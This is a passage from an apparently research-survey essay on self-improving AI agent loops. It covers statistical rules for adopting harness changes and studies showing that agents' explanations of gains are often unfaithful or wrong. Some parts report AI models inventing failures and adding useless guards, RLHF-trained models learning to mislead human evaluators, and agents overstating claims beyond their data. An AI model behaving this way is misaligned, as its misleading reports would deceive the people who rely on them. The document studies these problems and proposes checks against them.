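The gains were smaller on five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench. Average scores over two runs rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

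In both sets of games, the agent adapted its harness to the game it was playing. The results are good evidence that rewriting a harness can help within a task, but they don't test whether the lessons carry over to other games. To find out which tool or note mattered, researchers would need to run an ablation, removing one component and measuring what changes.

### Simple baselines for code evolution

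The same question arises for systems like AlphaEvolve that search for better programs. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tries two much simpler methods. Random sampling uses a model to generate many independent programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch, shows the model a few randomly chosen programs that ran successfully, and generates another batch.

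The complex system was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, for the mathematical problems and programming contests. For the machine-learning competitions, it was AIDE, which was built for them. The last two columns show the number of problems on which each simple method did at least as well as the complex system.

| Problems | Complex system | Budget per problem | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
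|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical bounds | ShinkaEvolve | $20 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 24 hours | 2 | 6 |
| 10 optimisation contests | ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs | 8 | 8 |

The results in the first two rows are too close to show that sequential sampling is better, especially as the team had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem. But there is no sign in them that the extra machinery helps. A poor set-up probably doesn't explain this, since the team tuned some of ShinkaEvolve's settings and had help from one of its creators.

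The mathematical problems also show that matching the budget isn't enough. On a problem about packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve found the best known kind of result in all three runs when its prompt contained expert hints, but in only one of three without them. Gideoni and colleagues therefore gave every method the same plain prompt. On another problem, they rewrote the mathematical formulation so that the search covered more functions. All three methods then improved the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482 (lower is better), so it would have been wrong to credit the gain to the search algorithm.

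In a fourth experiment, the methods designed small programs that call a language model several times to answer questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. The search scored each design three times on the 30 questions from 2024. On the 2025 questions, the scores of the winning designs from every search method dropped by more than 10%, compared with about 5% for asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. That simple vote also beat all of the winning designs on the 2025 questions. When the team scored the designs ten times instead of three, ShinkaEvolve's had a 49% chance of beating random sampling's in a given run.

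### A rule for adopting a change

Someone still has to decide when the evidence is good enough to keep a change. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a rule for harness changes prompted by failures, which may fix those failures but harm performance on tasks that used to work.

Let Z be the agent's current failure rate. Let L be what the change contributes to the overall average through improvement on the failed tasks, and let D be the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks that previously succeeded. In the worst case every change on those tasks is a loss, so

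overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D.

Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks, and a change raises the average score on those tasks by 20 points, which adds 6 points to the overall average. If scores on the other 70% move by 5 points on average, they lower the overall average by at most 3.5 points, so the net gain is at least 2.5 points.

In practice all three quantities are estimates, so the rule adopts the change only if the estimate of L meets a set minimum, the estimate of D does not exceed a set maximum, and the guaranteed gain stays positive after subtracting the margins of error.

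The guarantee assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that neither the reward nor the mix of tasks changes as the agent evolves. The validation tasks must be separate from the failures that inspired the change. The system must run both versions afresh on these tasks and collect new data after each adoption. The permitted chance of error must also be divided among the steps, so a team that wants at most a 5% chance of error over 50 steps can allow only 0.1% for each. Under these conditions, the guaranteed gains add up over the whole sequence.

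The rule needs a lot of data. Under the paper's bound, estimating just the failure rate to within 2.5 points with 95% confidence takes about 2,950 independent tasks. It needs even more as an agent approaches a perfect score, because the remaining gains are smaller.

Cai and colleagues tried a version of the rule on DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems, with 48 validation tasks in each of four settings. Three methods generated 288 candidate changes. On separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of each method's candidates appeared to meet the target, but the rule approved only two. One rejected candidate later showed a gain of at least 5.6 points on the separate tasks, but the original data had contained too little evidence to approve it.

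The rule is therefore safer for deciding what to adopt than for deciding what doesn't work. A lesson-writer that treated all 286 rejections as failed ideas would record many false negatives. An approval supports the claim that average performance rose, but doesn't show why.

### Spending reruns on the finalists

A loop needs to confirm only the few changes it might keep, so it doesn't have to repeat runs for every candidate. In the earlier example, that would take 6,767 runs, with 67 for each of the 100 candidates and 67 for the old setting.

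Suppose the loop runs each of the 100 candidates once, then retests the best five with new runs. The final averages must exclude the first scores, because the loop chose those five for scoring high. The correction then has to cover only five comparisons, which requires 42 runs for each of the five candidates and for the baseline. The total is 100 + 6 × 42 = 352 runs, about a twentieth of the original number.

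This will miss some good changes. With s = 2, if one change really adds 1.5 points and the other 99 do nothing, that change has less than one chance in five of reaching the top five after a single run. If there is room for more runs, the loop can add a middle stage. Gideoni and colleagues recommend retesting the top 20%, which they estimate costs half as much as testing every candidate on the larger set. In their AIME experiment, random sampling with a procedure like this found a design that held up on the 2025 questions and did about as well as a vote over ten answers.

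*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a working version for aerospace control problems. The system first runs an unchanged baseline with several seeds to measure the noise. Before ranking the configurations, it merges those that differ only in their seed, so a change like autoresearch's "random seed 42 -> 137" could not count as a new idea. It then reruns the top few with seeds that were not used to find them.

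This approach needs a first stage that is better than guessing. On Terminal-Bench, Zeng and colleagues found that choosing between two candidate skills (reusable written instructions) by running each once picked the better one 49.7% of the time. Language-model judges did no better, even though some of the skills were better than others. With that much noise, a single-run screen would choose candidates for the final test almost at random, and it would be better to test fewer candidates with more runs each.

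Confirming a gain may also do little to improve the system's final performance. Hu and Tang tested a rule that chose a candidate on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half. Over whole runs, the rule did no better than keeping whatever scored higher. The extra runs are easier to justify if the system stores explanations, as with the looser acceptance rules discussed earlier.

Rerunning the finalists of a search can't settle claims about the search process as a whole. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a loop that accepted seven rewrites of a research agent. It calls a definitive test of whether the improved agent is better at improving agents "prohibitively costly". That test would mean repeating the whole process with new seeds and evaluating each final agent on held-out tasks. Checking whether one of the seven rewrites helped would require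 rerunning only the versions before and after it.

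## Why true and false explanations read alike

Readers can rarely tell from an explanation whether the gain was real, because the writer usually had no information that could separate a real gain from a lucky one. They usually have to rely on the checks in the previous section, which all need new runs and take far more effort than reading the explanation.

### The argument

In the warm-up example, the model that writes the lesson receives the change, the training log and the higher score, but not what the old setting would have scored on a second run. Suppose the longer warm-up really adds 1.2 points in one case, while in another it adds nothing and the run was lucky. Both cases can produce the same log and scores. When they do, the model receives identical input and is equally likely to write the sentence about unstable early updates in either case.

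Bayes' rule shows what this means for a reader who wants to know whether the gain is real:

P(real | text) / P(luck | text) = P(real) / P(luck) × P(text | real) / P(text | luck).

The first fraction on the right is the odds that the gain is real before anyone reads the explanation. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often such an explanation follows a real gain with how often it follows a lucky one. If the explanation is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and reading it does not change the odds.

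In the earlier example of 1,000 ideas, 78 passed the test and 61% of those wins were false. A model can write a good explanation for every one of the 78. If the likelihood ratio is 1, a reader who picks the 20 most convincing explanations will get about 12 false ones, the same number as someone who picks 20 at random.

The ratio may be somewhat above 1 in practice, because real and lucky gains don't always leave the same record. Real gains tend to be larger, and a detailed log may show whether the loss stopped jumping. But an explanation that summarises the scores and the log adds no evidence about luck beyond what they already contain, and a reader who has only the explanation can't check it.

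### What a knowledgeable writer can add

So far we have assumed that the writer has only the record to go on. A language model has also been trained on many research papers, so it may be able to distinguish the kinds of change that usually help from those that almost never do. For instance, a well-informed writer would doubt autoresearch's "improvement" from a new random seed. If a model writes confidently about sensible changes and doubtfully about arbitrary ones, a reader who knows less can learn something from its text.

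Models have some knowledge of this kind. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that reads about two research ideas and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. It was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembled 11,488 such pairs to train small models for the same task.

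Experience with similar experiments seems to help models a good deal in predicting results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested predictions against more than 2,600 experimental records. Giving models knowledge from earlier experiments in the same environment raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27. Adding this knowledge could improve the ranking more than switching models or having the model reason for longer.

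Suppose a lesson-writer could sort single changes with the same 63.6% success rate, writing a confident explanation for 63.6% of the real gains and only 36.4% of the lucky wins. A confident explanation would then have a likelihood ratio of 63.6 / 36.4, or about 1.75. False wins would still make up about 48% of the confidently explained changes, a useful improvement on 61%.

A second independent test does much better. If it passes 60% of real improvements and 5% of useless changes, as in the original example, its likelihood ratio is 12. Only about 12% of the wins that pass this second test would be false.

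The writer's knowledge may also help less than this calculation suggests, because the agent has usually chosen changes that it expected to work. If the same model then explains the results, it has already used much of its knowledge to choose the changes, and most of the lucky wins will come from changes that it also considers sensible, such as a longer warm-up.

This kind of knowledge is also available before the run. A system can therefore prompt the model for the probability that a change will work before there is a score to influence the answer.

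An experiment could measure how much the explanations help readers tell real gains from lucky ones. Researchers would collect a few hundred apparent gains from a working loop and rerun each one often enough to establish which were real. A model would write its explanations from the original records alone, and readers who didn't know the rerun results would estimate the chance that each gain was real. The likelihood ratio for "convincing" explanations is the share of real gains whose explanations readers found convincing, divided by the same share for lucky gains.

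One group of readers would need to see only the change and the score, to show whether adding the explanation helps. The model would also need to predict each result before the run, to show whether the explanation it writes afterwards adds anything to its prediction. The forecasting studies cover only the prediction step, since they score predictions about ideas, not explanations of results.

### Why the explanations sound confident

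Even a writer with good reason to doubt a result may not say so, and one cause is the prompt. The ReasoningBank prompts described earlier are requests to explain why a run succeeded or failed. Nakayashiki points out that the failure prompt, which in the released code also includes a request for "concrete, actionable recovery procedures", presupposes that something in the run was at fault.

In Nakayashiki's experiment, an agent chose the more reliable of two tools, and the tool then failed because of a temporary error that the experimenter had assigned. The model writing the lesson could see the tools' long-run records. In one case, the chosen tool had succeeded in 155 of its last 180 runs and the other in 119, and the log included a note that failures were independent one-off events. Grok 4.7 still wrote a lesson titled "Do not pick a tool from long-run averages alone", in which it called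 the historical success rate "a weak tie-break, not a health check".

That advice went against the best available evidence because of one chance event, though it sounds like an experienced engineer's and might be good in a system with real outages. In a similar case, Claude Opus 5.5 received the same instruction, wrote that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and recommended keeping the better tool. So a presupposing prompt doesn't always lead to a false explanation, at least when the record contains enough earlier runs to show how much results vary by chance. These single examples were chosen to illustrate how such lessons can read, and they don't show how often each kind occurs.

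In a more controlled study of models that propose changes to an agent's harness, *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models the records of a simple board game and a menu of four possible additions to the harness. One addition was a guard against a "special-rule violation", which the game could not produce. Every move in the records was legal and labelled as legal, but the instructions told the models that they were looking at failing games and should remove the failures.

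When the games contained no noticeable pattern, the models added the special-rule guard in 0 of 60 runs. When a few games happened to repeat a square, which broke no rule, they added it in 15 of 60 runs, and their explanations cited particular moves as likely violations. When the researchers inserted real violations, the models added the guard in all 60 runs, so they could recognise a genuine reason for it.

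Further tests showed that these invented failures depended on three conditions:

- The pattern had to resemble a rule from familiar board games. Three other regular patterns, such as moves along a fixed diagonal, produced no false diagnoses in 180 runs.
- The prompt had to leave open whether the game had further rules. Adding one sentence to say that the list of rules was complete reduced the count from 15 to 0.
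- The instructions had to presuppose failures. A neutral request for whatever guards the games warranted also reduced it to 0.

Prior knowledge can help a writer reject an implausible cause, but it also makes a wrong cause easier to believe when that cause resembles something familiar. In the first condition, the false explanation came from the models' prior knowledge that repeated positions matter in many board games.

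The 25% rate shouldn't be generalised, because one model, GLM-5.1, produced 11 of the 15 false diagnoses, two of the five models produced none, and the task was a toy game with a fixed menu. But a program checked every move, so there is no doubt that the models invented the failures.

Wang and colleagues also tried a loop that could add guards but never remove them. Although the instructions were neutral and every prompt reported a perfect score, 11 of 60 runs had added the useless guard by the fourth round. The team suggests that the repeated task of adding things itself pressured the model to find something to add. When the loop accepted a guard only if the model could cite a failure that the program confirmed, it never accepted the useless one. On games with real failures, the same rule still accepted both of the fixes that were needed.

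The study examined failures, so it doesn't show how often models invent causes for successes. However, prompts that ask for an explanation of a success have the same structure, and they contain no failure that a program could check for.

Working from a single run makes the problem worse, as the compatibility wrapper example showed for a successful run. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, note that a failed run can combine random slips, such as a mistyped search pattern or a one-off timeout, with real faults in the harness. Looking at that run alone is not enough to separate the two. They recommend grouping errors that recur across many tasks and comparing passing with failing attempts at the same task. In their framework, the analyser proposes no change to the harness if the tools worked properly and every retry failed on the substance of the task.

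Training probably makes these explanations sound more confident. Developers tune chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers. A rater can see whether an explanation is clear and sounds right, but usually can't repeat the experiment behind it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators with limited time, but no better at the tasks. The tasks were reading comprehension and programming, so this is only indirect evidence about explanations of experiments.

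### Placebo explanations and model judges

If explanations help readers judge a result, a real explanation should help more than one written for a different case. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. A statistical model made each forecast, and a standard method called SHAP calculated how much each input had contributed to it. A language model then turned these figures into a readable explanation. Readers judged which of four ranges the forecast's error fell into and rated their confidence.

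All the readers saw the forecast, the inputs, the SHAP figures and the forecasting model's general error rates. Some also saw the explanation for that forecast, and others saw a placebo, an explanation written for another week.

| Explanation shown | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.450 | 3.81 |
| For this forecast | 0.479 | 3.95 |
| For another week | 0.458 | 3.90 |

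The participants were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the explanations. Both models are now old, and newer ones may read more critically. The result is still relevant to automated loops, where a model is often the only reader, as in ReMe's accuracy check.

The three accuracies are statistically indistinguishable, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from real explanations. The confidence results are also less clear than the paper suggests. Real explanations raised confidence significantly (p = 0.002), while the effect of the placebos narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The data fit the paper's conclusion that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence, but failing to detect a difference between real and placebo explanations doesn't establish that they had the same effect.

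In another experiment, Lukassen and colleagues altered the inputs so that they no longer fitted the season, which made the forecasts unreliable. The same two models recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when shown the inputs and SHAP figures, but only 15% when also shown an explanation. The explanations correctly described how the forecasting model had used the altered inputs, but made the result look sensible. An accurate account of a calculation can therefore make it harder to notice that the input data were bad.

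Models that judge texts also give reasons that depend on irrelevant cues. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five small open models to choose the better of two summaries and explain the choice. In most of the experiments, the two summaries had the same content in different words. The models could answer "Tie", but when the prompt asked only for a verdict and a short explanation, they almost never did and instead gave reasons for preferring one summary.

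The researchers also attached false labels saying whether a language model or an older method had written each summary, then revealed the true labels. The judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries were the same. In another version, a judge had to write notes supported by quotations and then score the summaries from those notes alone. This reduced the changes to between 5% and 22% of cases.

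Part of that improvement may reflect caution. Without labels, judges using fixed notes called 82% to 94% of the equivalent pairs a tie, so they probably had fewer preferences to reverse. Tapwal and colleagues don't report confidence intervals, and larger models may behave differently.

Asking the judges to reason about accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding did not stop redundant text from swaying them. With this method, padding one summary moved 9% to 14% of verdicts towards it, compared with 4% to 11% for the plain prompt. With fixed notes, the shift was at most 2%. Committing to the evidence before giving a verdict seems to have helped, but a lesson-writer can't do this if it learns the score first.

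### The same errors in people

Psychologists have found similar errors in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

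Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by looking for a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would. In another study they discussed, participants judged a job applicant and reported which facts about her had influenced them. Their reports closely matched the guesses of people who had only heard about the situation, but for most of the judgements the reports bore little relation to the facts' actual influence. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that such reports can be right when the real cause is also the obvious one, and the same is true of explanations by a knowledgeable lesson-writer.

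An even closer parallel comes from *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), in which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explain the choice. In some trials the experimenter secretly gave them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only about 13% of these trials. In the rest they usually explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning features that only the rejected face had.

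The researchers call this choice blindness. They also found no difference in how emotional, specific or certain the explanations of real and switched choices were, so a reader would have had little in the wording to show which explanations were invented.

These two studies are about faithfulness, since they concern people's reasons for their own choices. Other research covers judgements about events, which are what a lesson-writer makes when it explains a score. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people a passage about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who didn't know the outcome put the probability of a British victory at about 34% on average. Those who read the same passage but were also told that the British had won put it at about 57%.

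Fischhoff also told some groups that the war had ended in other ways, and they too judged the outcome they were given to be more likely. The outcome people were told also changed which facts in the passage they considered relevant. A lesson-writer that is given the score may select its evidence in the same way, treating the warm-up as important only after a good run.

Language models show related effects, though the cause may not be the same. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites work in which models' judgements of clinical timelines shifted after the models saw the outcome. Nakayashiki cites a replication of a study on legal responsibility in which hindsight affected language models much more than people.

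Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a decision. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions and gambles to students, giving them all the relevant information the decision-maker had. The students rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when the decision turned out well. Those who were asked said the outcome shouldn't count, but it still affected their ratings. Hiding the result until the evaluation is finished may therefore work better than telling evaluators to ignore luck.

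Scientists can turn this habit into a reporting practice by presenting a hypothesis they formed after seeing the results as if it had come first. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named this HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Kerr worried that readers would treat the data as a test the hypothesis had passed, even though the researcher had chosen the hypothesis to fit the data. One harm he listed was that a chance finding could become an accepted theory. He did not object to forming hypotheses from data, which is a normal part of research.

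Suppose a system stores the explanation "A longer warm-up prevents unstable early updates and improves accuracy" without recording when the model wrote it. An agent that reads it later can't tell whether the model predicted the gain and then tested it, or saw one good score and then looked for a reason.

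## Right results with wrong explanations

An improvement can have a false explanation even when every check shows that it wasn't due to chance. Fresh runs could confirm that the 500-step warm-up beats the 100-step one, but they wouldn't test the agent's claim that the longer warm-up works by preventing unstable early updates.

The claim could be wrong in several ways. Corrupted training images might be causing the jumps in the loss, and the longer warm-up might only reduce their effect. A longer warm-up also lowers the average learning rate (the size of the updates) over the whole run, and that may be what helps. Or the explanation may be true of this classifier but not of every model, even though the lesson is stated for all of them.

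A wrong explanation matters little while the agent keeps training the same classifier on the same data, but it becomes a problem when another agent applies the lesson elsewhere. If the images are clean or the learning rate is already low, a long warm-up might only waste training steps.

### Repairing a system without finding the fault

Researchers need to know the true cause to prove an explanation false, so much of the evidence comes from artificial systems. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) simulated organisms with 20 genes linked in a network, three external signals and three measurable traits. They broke each organism by locking one gene at high or low activity, or by leaving one signal permanently on. An agent had to name the fault and find an intervention that returned the traits to their healthy ranges.

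The agent could run up to 31 experiments, in which it could raise, lower or block genes and switch on signals. All the names were invented, so it couldn't recall the answer from its knowledge of biology. It also had to submit its diagnosis before testing any rescue, so it couldn't find a rescue by trial and error and then write a diagnosis to match.

The table gives average scores, in per cent, on the 20 organisms of medium difficulty.

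| Model | Diagnosis | Rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25 | 65 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20 | 90 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 10 |

The diagnosis score gives half credit for identifying the right component but the wrong type of fault. However, the published margin of error for Opus 4.6 is consistent with 11 complete diagnoses out of 20. Under stricter scoring on all 60 organisms, including easy and hard ones, Opus rescued 98% and correctly diagnosed 53%.

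A treatment can work without a correct diagnosis if it compensates for the underlying fault. Suppose a gene stuck at high activity drives a second gene, which pushes a trait too high. Blocking the second gene brings the trait back to normal while the first gene stays stuck. An agent that blames the second gene for the disease is wrong about the cause, even though its treatment works.

The gap between the two scores isn't surprising in itself, because several interventions may restore the traits but only one diagnosis is correct. A simple program that blocked each gene once and added up the effects rescued 70% of the organisms but correctly diagnosed 10%. A successful rescue is therefore weak evidence that the agent has found the fault.

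### Evidence that agents collected and did not use

Gogleva and colleagues could simulate every possible fault and experiment, which let them test several reasons for the wrong diagnoses. Too little experimenting was not the main reason, since 26% of diagnoses were right in sessions with more experiments than the model's median, compared with 29% in sessions with fewer. Most of the faults could also be identified. In 53 of the 60 organisms, either only the true fault fitted the initial symptoms or the available experiments could rule out every other fault that did.

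In 43 organisms, at least one rival fault fitted the initial symptoms but would have given a different result in some available experiment. Agents ran at least one such experiment before their diagnosis in 91% of sessions, yet only 30% of the diagnoses in those sessions were right. Agents typically ran another 16 experiments after first obtaining this evidence, so they had time to use it.

The 91% figure somewhat overstates what the agents knew. An experiment counts if it rules out even one rival, and organisms with rivals had 2.3 of them on average. The researchers also identified these experiments using the true network, which the agents couldn't see. But rivals can't be the whole problem, because agents did no better (31%) on the 14 organisms where only the true fault fitted the symptoms.

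In one session, an agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result was closer to what the true fault would produce than to what a fault in G008 would produce, but no difference was large enough to be decisive. The agent ran 14 more experiments and then blamed G008. After committing to that diagnosis, it ran the first experiment that clearly refuted it, in which a trait measured 0.60 where a fault in G008 would have given 0.79. Its rescue still worked, so a record of outcomes alone would show a success.

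Agents made the correct diagnosis 71% of the time when they had pushed the component that was actually responsible both up and down, but only 4% of the time when they had pushed it in one direction. They never diagnosed a component they hadn't tested. All seven models did best after testing in both directions.

Blocking and boosting the same gene may make its role easier to see. But an agent that already suspects the right gene is also more likely to test it both ways, so the association between two-way testing and correct diagnosis doesn't show that such testing improves diagnosis. One of the study's non-LLM baselines systematically blocked and boosted the genes and scored only 10% on diagnosis. Researchers could test whether two-way testing helps by randomly assigning some agents to test every suspected gene in both directions.

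### Working out what each explanation predicts

To find which step of the reasoning fails, the team replayed recorded sessions to all seven models and gradually removed help. The full logs came from the 43 organisms with a rival explanation that an experiment could rule out, and almost all of these logs were of Opus 4.6.

| What the model received | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two candidate faults, and what each predicts | 0.97–1.00 |
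| The full log, two candidates, and what each predicts for every experiment | 0.88–1.00 |
| The full log and two candidates | 0.51–0.74 |
| The full log only | 0.37–0.77 |

The models could find and interpret a decisive result in a long log if they knew what each fault would produce. Their accuracy fell when they had to work that out themselves. Gogleva and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to derive the predictions of competing explanations.

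A model that writes lessons also needs to work out what its explanations predict. If the long warm-up helps because it prevents unstable early updates, it should help less when the learning rate is low enough that the loss never jumps. The log may already contain runs that contradict this explanation, but the model won't notice unless it works out the prediction.

The diagnosis of the failure is plausible but not quite settled. Guessing between two candidates gives 0.50, so several models did little better than chance in the third condition. Qwen 3.5 scored 0.53 there but 0.77 when it had to name the fault without candidates. A model that can name the fault should be able to pick it from a pair. The team also limited replies to 1,024 tokens (several hundred words), which leaves little room for working through a 20-gene network. The predictions the team supplied came from the true network,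 so even a perfect reasoner might not have been able to derive them all from a typical log of 22 experiments.

Collecting evidence mattered too. GPT-4o diagnosed 9% of these organisms in its own sessions but 37% when reading the supplied logs.

The team also showed the models results that fitted both faults equally well. The models correctly called these results undetermined only 30% to 53% of the time. They usually chose the fault whose prediction was slightly closer, treating a difference smaller than the noise as evidence.

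### Accurate predictions from incomplete explanations

An agent can also get a result right with an explanation that leaves out part of the mechanism. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated laboratory where crystals have properties such as temperature, conductivity and resonance frequency. Hidden equations, newly generated for each task, determine how the properties affect one another. The agent reads measurements of earlier crystals, may experiment on one crystal, and then predicts the resonance frequency of another that obeys the same equations.

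The agent also writes down which properties affect which, and the equation for frequency. Yang and colleagues compare its list of causal links with the true one. Precision P is the share of the claimed links that are real, and recall R is the share of the real links that the agent claimed. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The project web page *Can an LLM agent discover a causal law* reports that, on systems with six variables, GPT-5.2-high predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time from 20 measurements and no experiments. However, its F1 score for causal links was only 0.47.

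The detailed results show a milder problem. Precision was 1.00 and recall 0.32, so every link the model identified was real, but it missed about two-thirds of them. It scored 1.00 on the links and weights in the equation for frequency, and all the missing links were between other properties.

Those links matter to anyone who wants to change the frequency and not just predict it. Suppose temperature raises conductivity, and conductivity raises frequency. An equation that contains only conductivity gives the right frequency for any crystal whose properties are known. But an engineer who can control only the temperature would wrongly conclude from the equation that changing the temperature has no effect.

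Experiments helped to fill in these links. With five measurements and 20 experiments it chose itself, the same model's F1 score rose to 0.80, and its prediction accuracy was 80%.

GPT-5.2-high predicted every frequency correctly on four-variable systems when it had three experiments and no earlier measurements, yet its written hypotheses scored only 0.32 for causal links and 0.34 for the weights in the frequency equation. Precision and recall were also both close to a third, which suggests that the model recorded a good hypothesis in about a third of the tasks and either none or an entirely wrong one in the rest. It probably used equations that it never wrote down. If so, the written explanations were unfaithful, and the low scores don't show that the model misunderstood the crystals.

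Some explanations didn't even fit the data the agent already had. In runs with GPT-5-mini, the final hypothesis matched the agent's own data 90.8% of the time when the prediction was right and 45.6% when it was wrong, according to the project's page. Adding a step that checked the hypothesis against the data before the agent answered raised accuracy on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%. The gain is six more correct answers out of 50, with one run per system, so much of it could be noise. But the step needs no new experiments, and a lesson-writer could use it to reject some false explanations before storing them.

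The error rates in these artificial systems can't be applied to real research. Each of Gogleva and colleagues' organisms had exactly one fault, and the crystals had at most seven variables. In real machine-learning experiments, several changes may jointly produce a gain, in which case no single cause is the right answer. The invented names also prevented the models from using scientific knowledge, which can help or mislead them in real work.

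### Correlated causes and stretched claims

*Position* (Eulig, 2026) gave coding agents a particle physics task that comes closer to ordinary research, although it still uses a simulator. The agents had to distinguish muons from electrons by the arrival times of photons at a single detector buried in ice. They ran the simulations, chose a measure that separated the two particles, and reported their findings. There were 20 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with two Gemini 2.5 models.

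Eulig judged that four Opus sessions and three Gemini sessions showed a pattern he calls "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism", in which the claimed separation was real but the agent's explanation conflicted with its own data or went beyond them.

Three of the Opus agents were misled by a correlated cause. They measured the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's time range. At a distance of 10 metres, this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents attributed the difference to the electron's compact shower of particles, which they thought concentrated light at the start of the event.

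Eulig measured the start directly by calculating the share of photons that arrived within one nanosecond of the first one. On the same events, this share was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, so the muons had the sharper start.

The agents' measure had worked because electron events at 10 metres contained about eight times as many photons. An event with more photons is more likely to include a few very late ones. If a late photon stretches an event from 40 to 100 nanoseconds, the first quarter of the event grows from 10 to 25 nanoseconds and includes more of the main burst. At 25 metres, where both particles produced only about four photons, the difference disappeared.

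These three agents correctly reported that their measure worked only at shorter distances, but they were wrong about why it worked. Their data contradicted their explanation, but they had not calculated the one-nanosecond share, which would have shown the contradiction.

In the other four sessions, the agents claimed more than their own tables supported. One Opus agent chose the spread (standard deviation) of arrival times as its measure. It claimed that the geometry of a muon's track produces a spread of 10–15 nanoseconds, but its table gave 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres and 6.52 for electrons. The measure did separate the particles at 20 and 25 metres.

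Eulig traced most of the muons' spread to a few late photons. Across many runs, removing the latest 5% of photons from each event cut the average spread at 10 metres from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds. The same agent had rejected a false hint in its instructions about which particle produced more early light, but it didn't check its own explanation as carefully.

In another session, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted that electrons would have the wider spread at every distance. In its data, electrons had the wider spread at 10 metres but the narrower spread at 20 and 25 metres.

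Some of these contradictions may be due to chance. Each run simulated only 50 events, and in 10 of 25 runs the difference in spread at 10 metres had the opposite sign from the pooled average. In a different session, Gemini 2.5 Flash called the spread a robust indicator although its result at 25 metres had reversed. The agent was wrong to dismiss this warning sign, but pooled data from many runs supported the direction it had claimed, so the reversal was noise.

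To catch stretched claims, Eulig proposes using the explanation to predict the result under a condition that the agent didn't use to support it. A person or program then checks the prediction against existing data or runs one more simulation. If the prediction fails, someone reviews the claim before anyone relies on it. For the warm-up lesson, the condition might be a different batch size.

This check flagged all four stretched claims. To flag the other three, Eulig had to recompute the result with a measure already known to be sound, which researchers wouldn't have for a new discovery. He classified the sessions by himself and designed both checks afterwards, so we can't tell from the seven out of seven how many new cases the checks would catch. A false explanation can also pass if it happens to predict the right direction.

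Instructions to be more careful had mixed effects. Under an open-ended prompt, three of five Opus agents gave a false explanation. When the prompt required them to plan plots, revisit them, and list what could be wrong, none of five did. But four of those five abandoned timing measures and gave no mechanism for their final choice, which for three of them was a simple photon count. Both Gemini agents that received the same instructions gave false explanations.

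### An audit of scientific agents

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for similar failures across a wider range of work. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains, from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown compounds.

The study's headline finding is that agents ignored evidence in 68% of a sample of 626 trajectories. The abstract presents this as a result across all configurations, but the whole sample used ReAct, one of the study's two harnesses, in which the agent writes out its reasoning between actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotated the trajectories by marking each hypothesis, test and piece of evidence, then linking those that the text connected.

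A trajectory counts towards the 68% if it contains even one piece of evidence that the agent never used. The figure therefore tends to rise with the amount of evidence agents collect, and it doesn't mean that they ignored 68% of it. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of leaving each piece unused, a trajectory with five pieces has a 23% chance of being counted, and one with 20 has a 64% chance.

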